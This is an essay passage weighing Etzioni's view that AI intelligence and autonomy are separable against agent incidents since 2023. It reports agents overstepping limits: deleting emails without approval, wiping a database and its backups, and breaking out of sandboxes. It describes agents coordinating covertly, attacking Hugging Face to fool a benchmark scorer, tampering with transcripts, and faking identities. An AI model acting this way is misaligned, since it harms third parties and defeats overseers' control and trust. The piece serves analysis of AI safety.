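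Another commenter, chaosmage, agreed about general AI but objected that the inseparability of intelligence and autonomy "would have to be shown with a lot more rigor", and asked whether Etzioni wasn't right that people shouldn't equate the two. Chaosmage has a point about the logic, because somebody still has to write the loop that turns a tool into an agent and give it access to something. Keeping the two separate can make sense even when they are easy to combine. But the loop produces a useful agent only if the tool can plan and recover from mistakes. As tools get better at this, turning them into agents takes less work, so intelligence and autonomy may be separate in principle and still tend to rise together.

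People also have strong reasons to write the loop. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools, because waiting for a person slows a system down and a system that chooses its own actions, including what to learn from, can become more intelligent. A trading firm whose staff approve every trade will lose business to one that lets its system trade without approval. Vold and Harris describe Bostrom's version of the problem for AI projects, in which a leader who pauses to make a system safe during a close race may lose the lead to a rival who doesn't.

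Etzioni can't easily dismiss this argument, because he used the same reasoning against slowing research in America while China pressed ahead. If competitors gain when one side holds back research, they also gain when it holds back autonomy. He could answer that governments often stop companies from competing by cutting corners, and that a law on autonomous systems would bind every firm in a country equally. That answer is reasonable for trading firms but much weaker for armies, because no government has authority over all the competing countries.

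This objection is about machines acting without approval. It doesn't suggest that they will develop wishes, and it gives people more reason to watch what they connect machines to, as Etzioni recommended. But it undercuts the reassurance in his remark that autonomy "still remains in our hands", because people may hold the decision and still lose a great deal by saying no.

### Harm without autonomy

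Approval protects people only if they understand what they are approving. Vold and Harris repeat an example of Russell's in which someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so everyone slowly suffocates. Russell meant this as a warning about badly specified objectives, but the same thing could happen if the machine only printed the recipe and people who couldn't check it followed it. Etzioni's program for reading cancer papers is safer mainly because doctors can test a treatment on a few patients first, whereas there is no separate atmosphere on which to test the catalyst.

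Vold and Harris also separate accidents of this kind from misuse and from structural risks, in which AI changes the situation people act in. They worry, for example, that AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. A system that helped one country find another's missile submarines might do so even if it only gave advice and officers made every decision.

Misuse is the case Etzioni grants most readily. He ended his lecture by calling AI "a fancy pencil" that people can use to draw beautiful or horrific pictures. But a pencil doesn't make anyone better at drawing, whereas a capable AI system could give a beginner some of an expert's skill at breaking into a network or growing a pathogen. The beginner supplies the goal and approves each step, so the system has no autonomy in either sense. Etzioni blamed the self-launching weapon's autonomy, not its intelligence, but here the system's intelligence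 is a large part of the danger.

Etzioni's responsibility rule can deter people who fear legal consequences, but it does little against an attacker who expects to die or never to be caught. In those cases, the people who decide what the system can do and who may use it are best placed to prevent the harm. A model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a pathogen, so its developer would have to limit the ability itself, or access to it, before anyone had chosen an application to regulate.

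## What AI agents have shown since 2023

Etzioni expected a system's autonomy to stay as narrow as people chose to make it, however capable the system became. Since 2023 companies have deployed many AI agents, and the agents' behaviour gives some evidence on whether he was right.

### The warning signs of 2020

In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni proposed four warning signs to wait for before worrying about superintelligence. He called them canaries, after the birds miners took underground to detect gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the article and disputes it passage by passage.

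One sign was a voice assistant that could hold a substantive conversation. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." Chatbots could handle such questions within about three years.

Etzioni also named self-driving cars that drive as well as people. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Its researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. That meets his standard, but only where Waymo operates.

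AI can now do part of what Etzioni wanted from an AI doctor. In a study that Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published in Nature in 2025, a chatbot and primary-care doctors each interviewed actors playing patients, using text chat, and specialists rated the chatbot higher on most measures. But Etzioni also wanted an AI doctor to consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected, and typed conversations with actors don't test much of that.

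The remaining sign was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. Etzioni's example was a teenager who decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking is going badly and practises it. This sign is the hardest to judge, because he gave no test for it.

Etzioni thought that once a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. The LessWrong reply objected that, by his own account, human-level AI would not be far off by then, while the preparation might take many years. It compared waiting to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic had begun. Etzioni had compared planning for very unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. The reply answered that human-level AI was much more likely to arrive soon than a house was to catch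 fire, which people insure against.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly supports him, arguing that engineers who put self-driving cars and AI doctors into practical use would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem, although those solutions might not work for more general machines. Etzioni chose his signs by intuition. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone later proposed a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries*, in which experts map how developments depend on one another and watch for those that many others depend on.

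### From answers to actions

At the 2023 Technology Policy Institute conference, Etzioni qualified his calculator comparison. He said a calculator "will always do its job", whereas generative AI is surprising and unpredictable. He still called it a tool with "very, very limited autonomy, if any".

Etzioni explained the unpredictability of AI models with a parable from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. An ant crossing a beach leaves a complicated track, but the ant is simple and mostly reacts to what is in front of it. Similarly, Etzioni said, a model's output depends entirely on its training data and the prompts people give it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unpredictable machine must have a will, but it is less help to users deciding what the machine can access, because they still can't foresee what it will do with that access.

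Etzioni later co-founded Vercept, a start-up that Anthropic acquired in 2026. Its agent looks at a user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out tasks. He told GeekWire in February 2026 that he had grown tired of flipping between windows to follow ChatGPT's instructions, and had asked it, "Do you work for me, or do I work for you?" His complaint fits Branwen's prediction that people would turn tools into agents because waiting for a human is slow. Etzioni didn't think agents affected his argument, and called them "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf".

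Etzioni's main complaint was that agents were unreliable. One request might save an hour and a half of work, while a nearly identical one might produce garbage. He also called Moltbook, a social network for bots, a "security nightmare", because its agents ran on people's own machines, had access to private information, and read text that anyone could have posted.

All of this is consistent with treating autonomy as something people grant. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. It defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who watches it, and the same model could work at any of them.

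But a limit on autonomy is only useful if the agent keeps to it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The article also describes a Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon study in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

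*AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Etzioni had worried about a very similar accident, involving disk space, since 1994. In another case, a man asked an agent to book him into a full gym class, and it worked out how to cancel other people's reservations. Neither case required the agent to have a goal of its own, and limiting each agent to the access it needed would have helped in both. A booking agent, for instance, does not need to be able to cancel other customers' bookings.

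### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent must use a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have no known solution.

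OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It tried to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another, but it let them install software through an internal service. Agents that were stuck found ways to use that service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and didn't assess its safeguards. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information.

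OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 joined an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, running their own code on the company's servers and obtaining some private data. Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a research cluster.

They did all this to get a passing score. Within four hours they could work out the hidden answer to any task, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). But they had read a paper about the benchmark and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how answers were obtained, and the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

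The agents also organized themselves without being asked. One assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access because the others might use them. Those are instrumental goals of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described, and they grew out of tasks people had set. The agents also identified what they didn't know about the scorer and designed experiments to find out, which is at least a narrow form of the learning Etzioni named as a warning sign in 2020.

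Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined it. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One paused, but continued when another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization. Some agents refused to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

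### Human error or rogue AI

Etzioni debated the incident in a New York Post video with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) reports that Etzioni blamed human error and Tegmark blamed rogue AI. Both dismissed corporate self-regulation as ineffective and favoured least access, which means granting no more permissions than a task requires. Years earlier, the Seattle radio station KUOW had interviewed them together as two optimists about AI.

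The word "rogue" has the same double meaning as "autonomy". ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) defines going rogue as acting beyond the task a system was asked to perform. The agents did that, which does not rule out human error. To others, the word suggests a machine with a will of its own, so Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

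People certainly made mistakes. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products and wasn't running its usual monitor of the agents' written reasoning. It calculated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp how important the messages were. Training had also rewarded similar cheating. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the security researcher Franziska Roesner blamed complex systems run "without much in the way of standard safeguards" and said the outcome would not surprise security experts.

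Shutting the agents down worked, but people had to notice the attack first. The agents had been on the message board since 8 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after a security alert. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the outside investigators studied had shown interest in tampering with those transcripts, though almost always to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely to deceive people.

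The agents' behavior supports Tegmark's reading. OpenAI had already refused them internet access and contact with one another, but they obtained both because they were good at finding security flaws. When staff rebuilt the internal service in early July and wiped an earlier message board, agents had a new one running within days. Greater capability therefore increased autonomy in this case, in the sense of acting without approval. A stronger Go program wouldn't have this effect, but an agent that is better at breaking into computers is also better at getting past the limits people set on them.

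Capability alone doesn't explain the attack, however. An unreleased model of roughly the same scale as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of it, while Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. It is hard to say how much more inclined the unreleased model was to attack without knowing how many agents ran on each. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This supports Etzioni's view that ability and conduct can vary independently, and it means that people can influence conduct.

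The evidence fits less well with Etzioni's preferred remedy, which is to limit what an agent can touch. In *Murphy's Law of AI*, a column summarized by GeekWire, he called the summer's break-ins entirely predictable and argued that better alignment (training systems to act as people intend) won't prevent the next one. OpenAI could have limited access further, for instance by installing the software in advance. But software enforces most such limits, and an agent that finds unknown flaws in software may find one there too. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) quotes researchers who said that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Limiting access makes an escape harder and less damaging, while alignment makes an agent less likely to attempt one.

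Least access would also have to apply to internal testing, where the incident arose. Rules for deployed applications don't cover such testing. If Etzioni wants the principle he shares with Tegmark to be binding, he has to give up part of his exemption for research.

The incident changed some minds. The economist Gans (2026), in *It’s worse*, had argued for waiting for evidence of harm, much as Etzioni did with his canaries. After reading the investigators' report, Gans concluded that the evidence had arrived. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

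### When agents interpret their instructions

During a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government-funded body that tests AI models, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. According to the institute's account, which Techdirt quotes, the agent invented several human identities to win approval for the code and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also wrote to real people to try to get them to run harmful programs.

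After reading the prompt that the institute published, the security technologist Bruce Schneier concluded in *Entries Tagged “AI”* (2026) that the models seemed to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. If so, better rules could fix the problem, but the more methods an agent can devise, the harder it is to list all the forbidden ones. Weld and Etzioni's planner depended on such a list, since it protected only what somebody had thought to include.

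Loopholes in instructions weaken Etzioni's assumption that people decide how much a machine may do. People give permission in ordinary language, which the agent has to interpret, and a broad interpretation can give it more autonomy than anyone intended. An agent that edits the record of its earlier activity can also make his responsibility rule harder to apply, because a court or an employer needs to find out what happened before holding anyone to account.

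Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during testing, ABC7 New York reported. Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told UW News that the company's later analysis showed the behaviour depended heavily on the models' tools, their access and the design of the experiment. People choose all three, which gives some support to Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy.

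But Smith still treated the model as a partial cause, since he said the behaviour depended on these choices and "not just on the model itself". Etzioni's critics can add that companies have a strong reason to keep giving agents more tools and wider access, because these make agents more useful.

### Building intelligence without autonomy

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build a highly intelligent system with almost no autonomy. He and his colleagues proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe an agent as having intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, that year to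 develop it.

The system's world model would propose theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. Its inference machine would then answer questions by weighing the theories' predictions. The system would treat a sentence written by a person as evidence that someone made a claim, which may or may not be true. Today's language models instead learn to imitate such sentences and then to earn rewards, and Bengio and his colleagues think this training can produce unwanted goals, including self-preservation.

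Russell's ocean catalyst example shows why weighing the theories matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns 90% probability to a theory on which the catalyst has a 0.1% chance of causing disaster, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 20%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2%. A system that used only the most probable theory would report 0.1%, and people might go ahead with the catalyst.

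Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set. This resembles the AI Guardians that Etzioni and his father proposed, except that Scientist AI would have no goals of its own.

The project makes sense only if Etzioni is right that intelligence and autonomy can be separated. But he treats them as separate by default in machines, while Bengio and his colleagues think developers will have to engineer the separation, because the usual ways of training capable models tend to produce agents.

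Cost is one obstacle, because weighing many theories takes more computation than producing one plausible answer. A system that only answers questions also has to compete with agents that complete tasks, and Etzioni's frustration with ChatGPT suggests that customers will prefer the agents. The guardrail partly addresses these problems, since a company could keep its agent and pay for the extra check.

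Timing is a harder problem, because a guardrail has to understand an agent's actions well enough to predict their effects, so its abilities must roughly keep pace with those of the agents it checks. Hundreds of agents were already capable of a coordinated break-in about a year after LawZero began. Many of their steps, such as leaving a note where another agent might find it, would look harmless to a system that judged each step separately.

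The Scientist AI design also doesn't stop anyone from turning the system into an agent with the kind of loop that Kawoomba described. The better the system predicted the effects of actions, the more capable that agent would be. Bengio and his colleagues recognize this danger, and a Scientist AI would need controls on who could use it and for what.
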